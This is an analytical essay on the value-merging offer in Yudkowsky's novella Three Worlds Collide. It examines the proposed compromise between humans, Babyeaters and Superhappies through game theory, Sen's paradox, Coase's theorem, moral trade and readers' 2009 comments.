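# Value merging in Three Worlds Collide and compromise between agents with different goals

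## The three species and the ideas needed to follow their negotiation

*Three Worlds Collide* is a science-fiction novella by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality. He published it in eight parts, starting on 30 January 2009, on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about self-deception and errors of reasoning. He said he wrote it "to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics and diverse other issues of rational conduct". Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. A naturalistic account does not rely on gods or on moral facts outside the natural world. The novelist Peter Watts recommended the story in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* while it was still appearing in daily parts. He compared it to a 1950s first-contact story by a Jonathan Swift who knew game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose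 results depend on what others choose.

In the story, a human crew meets two alien species. One horrifies the humans, and the other is horrified by them. In the fifth part, which a later rereading notice, *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)*, dates to 3 February 2009, the stronger aliens propose that all three species change their values until each can accept the result. This report calls that proposal "the offer". Yudkowsky wrote two endings and let readers' comments decide which counted as the true one.

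### The humans, the Babyeaters and the Superhappies

Yudkowsky sets the story in a future that he calls impossible. Artificial intelligence and molecular nanotechnology never worked, biotechnology only partly worked, and humanity nevertheless survived and learned to travel faster than light. Without artificial intelligence, people have to make the decisions on board themselves. Ships travel along starlines, which are wormholes that appear near stars. According to the opening part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, more than a billion starlines lead away from the Sun alone, and every world that humans have explored lies beyond the range of Earth's telescopes. A civilisation can therefore be one or two jumps from another without knowing it.

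A human science ship, the *Impossible Possible World*, follows a flaring starline from the colony system Huygens to the debris of a recent nova, where two alien ships also arrive. The human commander, Akon, is a professional administrator who listens to specialists and then decides alone. The Ship's Confessor is responsible for guarding the crew's sanity and has sworn never to lead.

The first aliens look like tall insects made of crystal. They open contact by transmitting a large part of their recorded culture, and the humans send back a selection of their own, leaving out the engineering behind any technology less than about a hundred years old. The alien recordings show adults hunting down and eating their own children, who have full-sized brains, can talk, and protest while it happens. The crew call the aliens Babyeaters, although "preteens" would be a better translation than "babies".

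The ship's psychologist works out how a species could arrive at this. The Babyeaters' ancestors spawned hundreds of young in a season, as many fish do, and took up a kind of farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees. They kept the whole tribe's young in common pens. A parent who put more young into the pen could expect more survivors, so no parent had a reason to hold back. The tribe could not feed them all, and it raised more offspring in total if the adults culled some. Tribes came to punish any parent who hid or spared a child. Honour, friendship and loyalty to the group later developed from the emotions that enforced this rule. The Babyeater word for *good* literally means eating children, and the same symbol means both *wrong* and mercy. The species later acquired the technology to bear a single child at a time but chose not to use it.

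The humans therefore can't resolve the dispute simply by pointing out a fact that the Babyeaters have missed. The Babyeaters love their children, and they see overcoming that love as the point of the sacrifice. One officer wonders whether the humans could persuade them that they are wrong, but the Confessor doubts that persuasion works like that. The psychologist adds that success might be worse than failure, because Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness and would hunt themselves to extinction if they came to see their history as humans do.

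The second aliens, called the Superhappies, arrive in *The Super Happy People*. Their own name for themselves is translated as a long string of superlatives. A single biological medium seems to carry both their heredity and their thoughts, whereas humans have a separate system for each. They share thoughts through sex. Once they had the technology, they abolished bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves. They do not say things they believe are false, which rules out fiction and most jokes. They can also feel what others feel, including members of other species, and learning about the Babyeater children incapacitates nearly their whole crew. Three specialists in such emergencies, the *kiritsugu*, take command, and one of them, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, conducts the negotiation.

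The Superhappies see human life as a source of pain. They ask why humans, who also prefer pleasure to suffering, did not repair themselves when they could. Akon realises that humans are now to the Superhappies roughly what the Babyeaters are to humans.

The three species rank in the same order by power. The human ship could defeat the Babyeater ship, whose drive reaction is about a tenth as strong, but could do nothing against the Superhappies. In *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter that contains the offer, the crew estimate the gap. They infer from delays in the conversation that Superhappies think fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans, and from the visible technology that they are some two hundred years ahead in human-equivalent time. The Superhappy ship feeds on nova dust and grows by 2 per cent an hour, which doubles its size in thirty-five hours. The crew expect that it can then split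 in two.

Running away would not help either, because nobody can close or hide an open starline and the Superhappies have faster ships. The human ship's engineer discovers late that an ordinary starship drive can make a star explode, which would destroy the star's starlines. Blowing up the star where the three ships have met would cut the three civilisations off from one another, but it would also kill everyone aboard the human ship.

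### Utility functions, deals and the lack of a deal

The Lady 3rd phrases her proposal in terms of *utility functions*. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what will happen, it compares its options by multiplying each possible outcome's number by its probability and adding up the results. The Babyeaters' utility function gives a higher number to a world where parents eat most of their thinking, talking children than to a world where those children all grow up. The numbers don't have to measure pleasure. A utility function can describe both the Superhappies, who care a great deal about pleasure, and the Babyeaters, who care about a sacrifice that grieves them.

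Talking about "the Babyeaters' utility function" means treating a species as a single agent, a simplification the story relies on heavily. Akon warns the Lady 3rd that he cannot speak for all humankind and that other humans might decide differently. She dismisses this concern, saying that if he is a fairly typical decision-maker, his choice is good evidence of theirs. One reader, commenting on the chapter, asked since when a species and not an individual had been the unit of decision. This is a serious objection, especially for the Babyeaters, whose children plainly do not share the preferences that the adults hold on behalf of the species.

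Akon sees the first meeting with the Babyeaters as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky gives the usual payoffs in his essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*. In each cell below, the first number is player 1's utility and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 1 cooperates | Player 1 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
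| **Player 2 defects** | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 2 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So player 1 does better by defecting either way, and the same is true of player 2. Both therefore defect and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off by its own values and none worse off. Moving from 2, 2 to 3, 3 is a Pareto improvement, but moving from 2, 2 to 5, 0 is not, because player 2 loses even though the total rises from 4 to 5. In the story, the human and Babyeater ships both hold their fire, which leaves each better off than if both had opened fire. Rescuing the Babyeater children by force would not be a Pareto improvement. Humans and Superhappies would prefer the result, and presumably so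 would the children, but the adult Babyeaters would be worse off by their own values.

The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they make no deal, and a party has little reason to accept a deal that leaves it worse off than that. When the Superhappies first make the offer, humanity's disagreement point looks dismal. The Lord Pilot says no, but the psychologist replies that refusal does not seem to be among the options, and the crew expect the Superhappies to change humanity anyway. The disagreement point changes when the engineer reveals that the ship can destroy the star, because humanity as a whole could then stay exactly as it is. But each party rates the disagreement point with its own utility function, and being left alone is worth less to the humans than it sounds because they care about the Babyeater children, whom nobody could reach once the starlines were gone.

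A *trade* is a deal in which the parties change what they do but keep the values they had. The exchange of archives between humans and Babyeaters is nearly a pure trade, because each side hands over a library and neither side's values change. One officer hopes for a larger trade with the Superhappies, based on comparative advantage, the principle that even a party worse at producing everything can gain by specialising in what it is least bad at. When he brings up interest rates, Akon replies that they "can fall into an open sewer and die". Akon's impatience is reasonable, since the Superhappies have not asked the humans for goods.

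*Value merging* means replacing the separate goals of several agents with one compromise set of goals that they all pursue. For example, the three species would merge their values on one point if humans and Superhappies came to want a harmless version of something only Babyeaters now want, and Babyeaters came to want only that version. A *values handshake*, a later idea, is a complete merger in which several superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task) agree to become one successor whose goals mix theirs in agreed proportions.

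### Three things "compromise" can mean

People use the word "compromise" for all of these arrangements, and it is worth pulling them apart.

Sometimes the parties compromise by *dividing resources*. Two heirs might split a farm in half, with neither having any say over what the other plants. The species in the story could divide the stars and starlines the same way, each running its own network as it liked and staying out of the others'.

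Sometimes the parties to a compromise *change their conduct*. Suppose the Babyeaters signed a treaty to stop eating children old enough to think, in return for human technology. This would be a trade, however much the thing traded matters morally. The Babyeaters would behave differently but still believe they had given up the best thing in their lives for better machines.

And sometimes the parties *change their values*. After such a change, a Babyeater no longer wants to continue the old practice, so it has no need to hold back from it.

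Asking what would happen if all enforcement stopped usually shows which arrangement is in place. An heir who wants the other half of the farm might move the fence. A Babyeater under treaty would go back to eating its children and would think it a duty. A Babyeater with altered values would no longer want to eat them, so the arrangement needs no policing, at least if the alteration lasts. This is an advantage when the parties cannot trust or watch one another.

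Changing a party's values raises a difficulty that a treaty or a division of territory does not. A party to a treaty can use the same utility function to judge the deal beforehand and again ten years later, but a party whose values have changed cannot. The Babyeaters facing the decision might find the new world appalling by their old values, while the Babyeaters living in it might be perfectly content by their new ones. Calling a change of values a Pareto improvement therefore means little unless one specifies whether it is judged by the values from before the change or after.

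The offer belongs to this last kind. The Lady 3rd proposes to "combine and compromise the utility functions of the three species", and she means it literally. She wants to alter living minds so that each species, including her own, comes to want different things. She also proposes some changes of conduct. The three would not become a single mind or a single species, but they would have "great common ground" on which to build a civilisation together.

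## What the Superhappies offer and what each species must change

Akon starts the negotiation by asking what the Superhappies could do with humanity and the Babyeaters. The Lady 3rd says she should hear a human proposal before giving hers, so that the humans will at least have thought about it independently. The humans have none, so she describes her side's plan.

The Lady 3rd's principle is that the three species should "combine and compromise" their utility functions until they "mutually satisfice", and that whoever demands a change should compensate the party that has to make it. To satisfice is to accept an outcome that is good enough without holding out for the best one. She therefore wants a world that all three species can live with, even if it isn't the one with the highest total satisfaction or any species' favourite. The Superhappies would presumably be happiest if nobody ate young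 of any kind, but they will settle for a world in which nobody eats young who can suffer.

She also calls the plan a starting point for further negotiations. Some readers took her at her word and wondered why Akon never made a counter-offer.

### The terms

The Babyeaters would go on eating their young, but only before the young become sentient and able to suffer. The Lady 3rd suggests altering the children's life cycle so that self-awareness develops only after the hunt. Much of the hunt could stay as it is. The Superhappies could give the young an instinct to run and scream, and could even have them voice simple objections without being self-aware.

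Humans and Superhappies both want this change, so both owe the Babyeaters something in return. They would adopt Babyeater values: each species would bear extra infants and eat most of them at almost the last stage before sentience. Everyone in the conference room freezes when the Lady 3rd says this. Akon's officers wanted the eating to stop and had not expected to be asked to take part in it.

One reader in 2009 was surprised that the Superhappies would agree to the eating of any young. The same medium carries their heredity and their thoughts, so they might well regard brain growth as a kind of thinking. The Lady 3rd's speech leaves it unclear whether they do, but if so, this clause is a bigger concession than it seems.

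Humans and Babyeaters must both give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In exchange, the Superhappies would move their own values towards those of the other two species. They would come to want pleasure obtained in more complex ways, learn to make art that humans enjoy, and acquire a sense of humour. They would make these changes on condition that their total pleasure does not fall significantly and that they still do not lie.

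The last part of the offer is a gift that the translation software can render only as "untranslatable 2". The Lady 3rd believes it would enhance what humans call love. A participant in the later discussion *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)* took it to be an ability to feel other people's emotions directly. The gift would also let humans and Superhappies have sex using mechanical aids. The Superhappies very much want this, so their offer is not entirely selfless.

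| | Must give up | Must take on | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Babyeaters** | Eating sentient children; bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | A life cycle in which children become self-aware only after the hunt | Two other species that bear extra infants and eat most of them before sentience; Superhappies with art, humour and more complex pleasures |
| **Humans** | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Bearing extra infants and eating most of them before sentience | An end to the suffering of Babyeater children; Superhappies with art, humour and more complex pleasures; untranslatable 2 |
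| **Superhappies** | Some of the simplicity of their pleasures, provided the total does not fall significantly | Bearing extra infants and eating most of them before sentience; art, humour and more complex pleasures | An end to the suffering of Babyeater children; an end to human and Babyeater pain; sex with humans |

The Superhappies give up very little, because nearly everything they agree to adds to their lives and they have protected their total pleasure in advance. The other two species must lose something that many of their members regard as part of who they are. Humans must also compensate the Babyeaters for a change that humans wanted but had never offered compensation for.

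### How a change in the Superhappies can pay a human

These terms involve no exchange of goods. The Lady 3rd says the humans will be compensated instead by a change in her own civilisation, which will come to contain "much utility in your sight" that it lacked before.

Her argument depends on the fact that humans care about more than their own lives. Someone who loves music would probably prefer that a distant planet had music, even if she could never hear it. From a human point of view, a huge civilisation with no fiction, hardly any jokes and only simple pleasures is something of a waste. If that civilisation takes up art and humour, the universe contains more of what humans value, even if no human ever sees the art. The same reasoning is supposed to work for the Babyeaters. Eating one's young is what they mean by *good*, so they should prefer a universe in which all three species do it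 to one in which only they do, provided that eating young who were never sentient still counts.

The value of what the Superhappies offer depends partly on how many of them there will be. One reader argued that because the Superhappies are growing in power so much faster than humans, the changes to them should matter most, and making them more like humans might be worth more than humans would lose by changing. Another reader started from the same premise but argued that if the Superhappies are going to be the main form of life in the universe, giving them even a weakened form of Babyeater values would be a disaster, and proposed destroying the Babyeaters' civilisation to prevent it.

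Some invented numbers show where the Lady 3rd's argument is vulnerable. Suppose that humans value the loss of pain, embarrassment and heartbreak at −30, the eating of infants at −20, a Superhappy civilisation with art and humour at +15, and the rescue of the Babyeater children at +60. The total is +25, so the deal looks attractive. But the Lady 3rd has already said that her people will probably have to change the Babyeaters by force, which means that they intend to rescue the children whether or not humanity agrees to change. The rescue therefore shouldn't count as a benefit of the deal, and without it the total is −35. Humans would be better off if the Superhappies saved the children and left humans as they were, unless humans care a great deal about Superhappy art and humour or untranslatable 2 turns out to be very good.

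Many readers did not care about the art and jokes. One called the deal "preposterously one-sided" and said the Superhappies were offering basically nothing of value to either of the other species. Another complained that the Superhappies had misread humans as "symmetrists", people who want every concession matched by a similar one. This reader argued that humans don't need the Superhappies to develop a sense of humour, and that the Superhappies could stay exactly as they are and ask for less. Humans might then lose only bodily pain and the worst anxiety and depression, and receive untranslatable 2. This is a good objection because the reader accepts the idea of compensation and disputes only the form the Superhappies chose for it.

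The Superhappies could also have made a much smaller change to themselves. In the third chapter, the Lady 3rd explains that they never thought to exclude pain from their faculty for feeling what others feel. If they met a species they could not repair, they would alter the faculty to replace the shared pain with an urge to relieve it. A reader of that chapter noticed that Akon could have used the same argument. The Superhappies prefer not to modify themselves while easier options remain, and humans have kept their pain because they don't know how to remove it without damaging other things they value. The two positions seem symmetrical to me, but the argument would not have protected humanity for long.

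Superhappies altered in this way would still feel an urge to relieve human pain and have the ships to act on it.

### Akon and his officers

Akon at first finds the proposal "unbelievably civilized" and thinks it may even be the best general procedure for meetings of this kind. He nods while thinking, and when the Lady 3rd asks whether the nod means assent, he says it is only acknowledgment. She asks him to hurry, because Babyeater children are dying while he decides.

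His admiration is easier to understand given the crew's own best idea. Just before the call, the Master of Fandom, who reports suggestions from the rest of the ship, had summarised the ones worth considering. The humans would ask the Superhappies to alter the minds of Babyeater children so that they did not grow up wanting to eat their own young. They would sterilise the adults and imprison any who resisted. If prison proved too expensive, they would kill most of the prisoners and keep enough alive to preserve the culture for the children. Humanity would supply capital and labour for the invasion, and the Superhappies would supply the technology. The plan offers the Babyeaters no compensation. The crew had already noticed that the Superhappies could treat humans similarly.

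Akon is right when he tells his officers that the Superhappies have offered humanity more than humanity was going to offer the Babyeaters. He adds that they seem like a people who would have proposed the same solution from a position of weakness, which is much more doubtful. One reader suggested imagining the roles reversed, with technologically advanced Babyeaters making a lopsided offer to primitive Superhappies and then destroying their ship when they refused. Another argued that fair-minded Babyeaters would never have come up with these terms if they had been the stronger party. The terms do seem to reflect the Superhappies' own values, since they treat the Superhappies' horror of pain as fixed and the Babyeaters' attachment to a painful sacrifice as something to adjust.

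The Lord Pilot objects that the Superhappies want to turn humans into something inhuman, and on that view no amount of art or humour could make up for the loss. The Lord Programmer tells him to give the others a better option or shut up, since the Superhappies are smarter and faster and humans can't hold them off. This reply addresses whether humans can prevent the change, but not the Pilot's claim that the change would be terrible. It also no longer holds a few minutes later, when the Ship's Engineer reveals his discovery about exploding stars. Several of the officers seem prepared to die to use it. The Lady Sensory says that she cares "a whole lot" about dying, then adds "But..." and bows her head.

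Akon asks what would happen to the Babyeater children, and accepts the offer.

### What happens to the Babyeaters when they refuse

The Lady 3rd predicts that the Babyeaters will probably refuse and that the Superhappies will have to impose the changes by force. When the Babyeaters do refuse, she reports that the negotiations have failed "as predicted", and the Superhappies destroy the Babyeater ship. The Superhappies plan to go home, then return and sweep through the Babyeaters' starline network. She expects transforming the species to take several weeks. One reader found this suspiciously quick and wondered whether anyone could do much in that time except kill most of the population.

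This is hard to reconcile with a search for terms that all three species accept. If the Babyeaters reject an offer, that is evidence that it was not good enough for them. A reader of the seventh chapter suggested that the Superhappies could have offered more until they found terms the Babyeaters would accept, even if the Superhappies themselves would not. The two sides could then have bargained over the gap between those terms and the Superhappies' own proposal. The Superhappies have an excuse for not trying this, because children die every day that bargaining continues. It is also possible that no terms would have satisfied both sides, but the Superhappies didn't find out.

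The Superhappies still plan to adopt some of the Babyeaters' values after the Babyeaters reject the bargain. When a reader asked why, Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the Superhappies are being nice, and that they are more or less meant to be as nice as an alien species could be while remaining opposed to human values. Adopting these values is therefore less like completing a trade than like a government compensating someone whose house it takes to build a railway. The government pays what it considers fair and builds the railway even if the owner refuses.

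Two readers argued about whether such a change would amount to killing the Babyeaters. One said that turning him into a completely different person would be murder even if it left him healthy, and that doing the same to a whole species would be genocide. The other agreed about individuals but denied that a culture is a person. He said one could in principle separate the adults from the children and modify only the young who were not yet sentient, so that no sentient being was killed or altered. The Lady 3rd's changes to the children's life cycle might meet that condition, but her demand that the Babyeaters give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles would not if it applies to living adults.

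Akon's consent doesn't count for much either, given what his officers expect to happen if he withholds it. A participant in *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)* pointed out that the Superhappies are inconsistent, because they justify intervening on the grounds that adults disregard what their children want, and then disregard what the adults want. The Lady 3rd could reply that the adults are inflicting suffering on someone else and the children are not. This is a reasonable reply about children's pain, but it gives her no reason to remove the pain of an adult who would rather keep it.

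### Readers who would have taken the deal

The TV Tropes page on *Three Worlds Collide* describes two endings. In one, humanity goes through with the change. In the other, the crew prevent it by blowing up the star of the human colony Huygens, which kills billions of people.

Many readers would have chosen the change. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, an essay on a storytelling wiki, lists a preference for that ending among the most common reactions to the story. It gives no count, but the comments from 2009 contain plenty of examples. One reader would have accepted partly because the Superhappies were expanding so fast that they would soon find another route to humanity, though he said he would probably have accepted even without that risk. Another thought the terms "not all that bad" compared with the alternatives, provided that removing pain did not damage the rest of the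 mind and that the infants had never been conscious.

A third would have refused the offer if it had been a simple gift, but could not imagine choosing the deaths of fifteen billion people over accepting it.

The third of these readers was saying only that the deal was better than a supernova, not that it was fair. A person can hand over a wallet for a similar reason, to avoid being hurt.

An essay on All The Tropes suggests why so many readers found the change tolerable. It reads the story as a warning against wireheading, or stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly and doing nothing else with one's life. People recoil from wireheading because they also want to have friends, discover things and make things. But the Superhappies have friends, explore space and have better technology than anyone else in the story. The essay describes the choice as one between a dissatisfied Socrates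 and a satisfied Archimedes, and argues that it is hard to make the case for Socrates.

This probably explains why readers didn't find the Superhappies pathetic, but it is less convincing as a defence of the offer. The Superhappies have to promise to learn to make art that humans enjoy, which suggests that Archimedes is missing a few things at first. A reader could also think the Superhappies' life is good and still object to being made to live it. One commenter said the plan was "not a compromise, but an order", because a party that strong can get agreement to anything by argument, trickery or force.

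Others thought Akon could have got better terms. One suggested that the Superhappies switch pain off by default and let anyone who wanted it switch it back on. This would protect children, who have not chosen to suffer, and leave the choice to adults who had thought about it. Readers in the 2009 comments and the later rerun also proposed that Akon ask for untranslatable 2 first and discuss everything else afterwards, when humans could feel their children's pain for themselves and might see the Superhappies' point. One of these readers also wanted to give untranslatable 2 to the Babyeaters, expecting that adults who felt the children's pain would soon stop eating them. Another participant replied that the Babyeaters want the eating to hurt them.

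The most promising suggestion in that discussion was to warn the Superhappies that many humans would kill themselves if the plan went ahead. Another participant praised this as sound negotiating technique, since it appeals to something the other side already cares about. Akon could have told the Lady 3rd that her cure would cause a great deal of pain, without having to persuade her that pain has any value.

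## Why the species do not simply leave one another alone

Other readers wanted no deal at all. One commenter on *Three Worlds Decide* asked why humans couldn't let the Babyeaters keep their customs and expect the same treatment in return. A contributor to TV Tropes' *Headscratchers / Three Worlds Collide*, a page for fans' questions about the story, wanted each species to keep its own way of life, on the principle that "What others do within their own borders is their own business." The contributor conceded that a single hostile species is enough to start a war, but thought the other two could at least offer peace.

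Self-interest can also be a reason to leave other species alone. A reader of the third chapter opposed attacking the Babyeaters because the next species might be stronger than humanity, and humans would then want it to follow a rule against interfering. Weak species gain a lot from such a rule, but the strongest gains very little unless it worries about meeting one stronger still, and the Superhappies show no sign of worrying. When Akon protests that humans chose to live as they do, the Lady 3rd replies that this "matters less to our values than to yours".

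### Preferences about others

Separation would work well if the three species cared only about their own lives. But they also have *preferences about others*, meaning that they care how other agents live even when it doesn't affect their own lives.

The human preferences are obvious from the crew's first discussion. The Lord Pilot says that if human society lets the eating continue, he will resign from it and take an army to the Babyeater worlds with his friends. The Superhappies also seem to care about the children themselves, not only about the pain they share when they learn of suffering. One reader remarked that they could avoid that pain by not looking for miserable children, but the Lady 3rd talks about answering any child who calls for pain to stop, and a child goes on suffering whether or not a Superhappy hears of it. The Ship's Confessor makes the same point about the human crew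 when he tells Akon he is glad they met the Babyeaters, because otherwise the children would still have died and nobody could have helped them.

The Babyeaters want converts. They send the humans a long poetic argument for eating one's own children, on the grounds that heavier culling speeds up evolution, supported by quotations from human authorities on sacrifice, including Hitler. In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the Master of Fandom reports that nearly all the aliens in Babyeater science fiction eat their young too. In the few stories where they don't, the explorers have to exterminate them.

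One reply on TV Tropes overstates the hostility by saying that each species sees the other two as irredeemably evil and finds peace unacceptable. The Master of Fandom insists that the Babyeaters aren't evil, the Confessor says that Superhappy civilisation is not hateful to humans, and the Babyeaters hold their fire even after learning that humans spare their children. A more ingenious reply was that a species that really believed in leaving others alone would probably avoid contact with species that didn't, so explorers would tend to meet species that interfere. That may be right, but a tolerant species might still be curious about a nova.

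Akon complains that empathy and a sense of fairness have only brought the three species close enough to be horrible by one another's standards. A commenter on *Three Worlds Decide* concluded that empathy is bad in the long run and that only truly selfish species can get along. This seems partly right, since two species that cared only about their own comfort could divide the starlines and have little left to quarrel about.

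It is less clear how strong the human preferences would have been once acting on them required sacrifices. The Confessor, who was born on Earth five hundred years earlier, expects that people would have been briefly outraged, waited for somebody else to act, and then got used to the situation. Akon tells him he is wrong about what humans have become. But one reader of the seventh chapter would have cut the Babyeaters off and left the children to their fate, and compared this to buying ice cream instead of saving starving children in Africa. If most of humanity felt that way, separation would suit humans better than the officers' speeches suggest, though it still wouldn't suit the Superhappies.

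### Sen's paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that when people have preferences about others, even a very small right to be left alone can conflict with the Pareto principle, which requires society to rank one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. The right requires only that at least two people each have the final say over one choice between two outcomes. Sen proved that no method of ranking outcomes can satisfy both requirements for every possible set of preferences and still always leave a best option.

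His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people. The first, a prude, would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let the second man be corrupted by it. The second man would most like the prude to read it. His next choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it, which he thinks would be a waste.

Whether the prude reads the book is his own business, and he would rather not, so "nobody reads it" beats "the prude reads it". The other man has the same right and wants to read it, so "the other man reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both men would rather the prude read it than the other man, so "the prude reads it" beats "the other man reads it". The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it under one of the two principles.

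In a version with humans and Babyeaters, humans decide whether to start eating infants who are not yet sentient, and Babyeaters decide whether to stop eating sentient children. In this invented ranking, 4 is best and 1 is worst, and each cell lists the humans' number first.

| | Babyeaters eat sentient children | Babyeaters eat only the not yet sentient |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans eat no infants** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
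| **Humans eat infants before sentience** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If each species has the final say over its own practice, the humans eat no infants, since they prefer the top row whatever the Babyeaters do. The Babyeaters choose the left column, which they prefer whatever the humans do. The two species end up at 2, 2, though both would rather be at 3, 3. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, and here the players get the worse outcome because each species leaves the other's practice alone.

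The example works only if the Babyeaters care more about converting humans than about which of their own young they eat. Their poem suggests they care a good deal about converting humans. But their refusal of the Superhappies' terms suggests they care more about their own practice, although those terms demanded other changes too. If they prefer the top left cell to the bottom right one, the paradox disappears. Leaving one another alone would then be consistent with the Pareto principle, and humans would have to accept it.

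Even so, the table leaves out the Babyeaters' children. Sen's right covers choices that harm nobody else, such as what a man reads, but eating a child harms the child. If the children had a ranking, they would presumably put both cells in the left column at the bottom. A border around the Babyeaters encloses the children together with the adults who eat them, and calling what happens inside it the Babyeaters' own business assumes that the children belong to their parents.

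### Which party should change

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that when one party's way of life hurts another, the harm is reciprocal, because stopping the first party hurts it in turn. He discussed an old English lawsuit in which a confectioner had used noisy machinery for many years before the doctor next door built a consulting room against his kitchen wall. The doctor sued and won. Coase pointed out that protecting the doctor harmed the confectioner, and that there would have been no dispute if the doctor had built somewhere else. He thought the court should ask which harm was more serious to avoid. He also argued that if the two men could bargain at no cost, they would settle on the same use of the land whichever of them won, and the verdict would only decide who paid.

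The Superhappies are in a position similar to that of a doctor who is disturbed by a neighboring confectioner's machines but could move his consulting room. Human pain hurts them partly because humans feel it and partly because the Superhappies have a faculty that reproduces it. They could alter that faculty, but they would prefer that humans stop feeling pain first.

The reader who noticed that humans could claim the same reluctance expected the Lady 3rd to reply that her people would work out how to remove human pain safely. Instead, she is baffled that humans haven't done it already, and he took her bafflement as a sign that she doesn't understand humans well enough to be trusted with the job. This seems right, because someone who can't see what pain is connected to is quite likely to damage something else while removing it. Another reader mentioned people born unable to feel pain, who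 may not notice injuries until they become serious. The Superhappies could presumably supply some other warning signal, but they would first have to know that humans needed one.

By Coase's test, it seems the Superhappies should be the ones to change, at least as far as their own discomfort is concerned. They would have to adjust one faculty, while all humans would have to give up pain, embarrassment and heartbreak.

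The comparison with Coase's doctor fails because the doctor wanted quiet and had no views on how the confectioner ought to live. The Lady 3rd's people would want to relieve a human child's pain even if they stopped sharing it. The humans are in the same position with the Babyeaters. They could perhaps train themselves not to mind the children's deaths, but the children's brains would still take about a month to dissolve in their parents' stomachs.

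Coase also took what people want as given. In the story, parties can change how much things hurt them, which affects the bargaining. A species that is easily hurt can demand that others accommodate it, but it is also easy to threaten. One commenter on *Three Worlds Decide* suggested that humans threaten to hurt themselves unless the Superhappies offer better terms.

### Trading conduct and keeping values

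Differences in moral views can make a trade possible. The philosopher Toby Ord called this *moral trade* in a 2015 paper of that name. A meat-eater who cares most about world poverty might agree to give up meat if a vegetarian gives part of her income to a poverty charity. Both think the deal makes the world better, and neither has to change their moral views. Ord noted that each side must trust that the other will keep its word and wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal.

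*Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, and animal welfarists, who object to the suffering in it. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning a fight worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each, so any arrangement that both value above 50 is better for both. The essay suggests that such arrangements are possible because ecologists may care more about the variety of species than the number of animals, and some might even be satisfied with lifelike robot animals whose suffering switches off when something eats them.

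The robots closely resemble the Lady 3rd's children, who run and scream without being self-aware. But an ecologist who accepts robots already cares mainly about the spectacle, whereas Babyeaters care about overcoming their love for a child. A parent who eats a child that was never self-aware may not feel that he has overcome anything.

A poster in *Maximum Fun Fun Ultra Super Happy People and the Babyeaters*, a thread on the gaming forum Apolyton, proposed a trade between humans and Babyeaters that left out the Superhappies. The two species would develop technology to speed up digestion, so that the eaten children died in hours instead of months, and perhaps to anaesthetise them. In return, humans would modify the womb so that the body reabsorbed dead foetuses and spent eggs, which would mean that humans, in a sense, ate their babies too. The poster added that this would also free women from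 periods.

This is a real moral trade, since both species keep their values and the children would suffer far less. But the children would still die, and the Babyeaters probably would not accept either half of the trade. An egg that the body reabsorbs is not a sacrifice for anyone. Offering anaesthesia might be worse than useless, because the Babyeaters use one symbol for both *wrong* and *mercy*.

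Humans might have done better to offer what the Babyeaters asked for. They could have agreed to eat infants that were not yet sentient, however much it disgusted them, if the Babyeaters spared the children who could think. The Superhappies' offer includes the same exchange but also requires a change of values.

The treaty would have been very hard to enforce. The psychologist says that Babyeater honour is much stronger than the human kind, which ought to make them good treaty partners, but this treaty would have required every parent to spare their children, and the Babyeaters' strongest instinct is to punish anyone who does. They tend to treat an error shared by a large group as a reasonable mistake, so they might have tolerated a treaty their whole civilisation had signed, or they might have executed the negotiators. Humans would have needed inspectors on every Babyeater world to watch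 for parents who still ate their children because they believed it was right.

Humans had something to trade with the Superhappies as well. Akon privately tells the Confessor he is troubled that human doctors only partly numb the area when a ten-year-old breaks a finger. Humanity could have promised full pain relief for every child and asked the Superhappies to leave the adults alone. The Lady 3rd rests much of her case on children, who have no theory about the value of pain, so this offer would have met her strongest argument with a change many humans would gladly accept.

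But humans had no way to hold the Superhappies to such a deal. As one reader observed, the crew's only evidence that the Superhappies don't lie is that the Superhappies said so. Rescuing the Babyeater children, the most valuable thing the Superhappies could do for humans, also fails Ord's second condition because the Superhappies were going to do it anyway.

Several readers hoped that the ability to explode stars would give the humans equal bargaining power. One wanted the Confessor to threaten to blow up the star unless the Superhappies agreed to fix the Babyeaters and leave humanity untouched. The Superhappies might not have believed this threat, because carrying it out would also abandon the Babyeater children, and they knew how much the crew cared about those children. Another reader saw this problem and recommended automatic detonators. The humans would then be negotiating by threat,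 and the Superhappies would have good reason to strike first.

### Who can consent

Another reader of *Three Worlds Decide* thought that individuals should decide, and would have let members of any species choose any combination of the three ways of life. A Superhappy could even choose to feel pain and eat babies. This is attractive for adults deciding about their own pain. One person could give up embarrassment while her neighbour kept it.

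Leaving one another alone also avoids asking Akon to speak for humanity, which one reader compared to asking Columbus to speak for all of Eurasia. When the Lady 3rd accepts his answer as a guide to everyone else's, she confuses predicting a decision with having the authority to make it.

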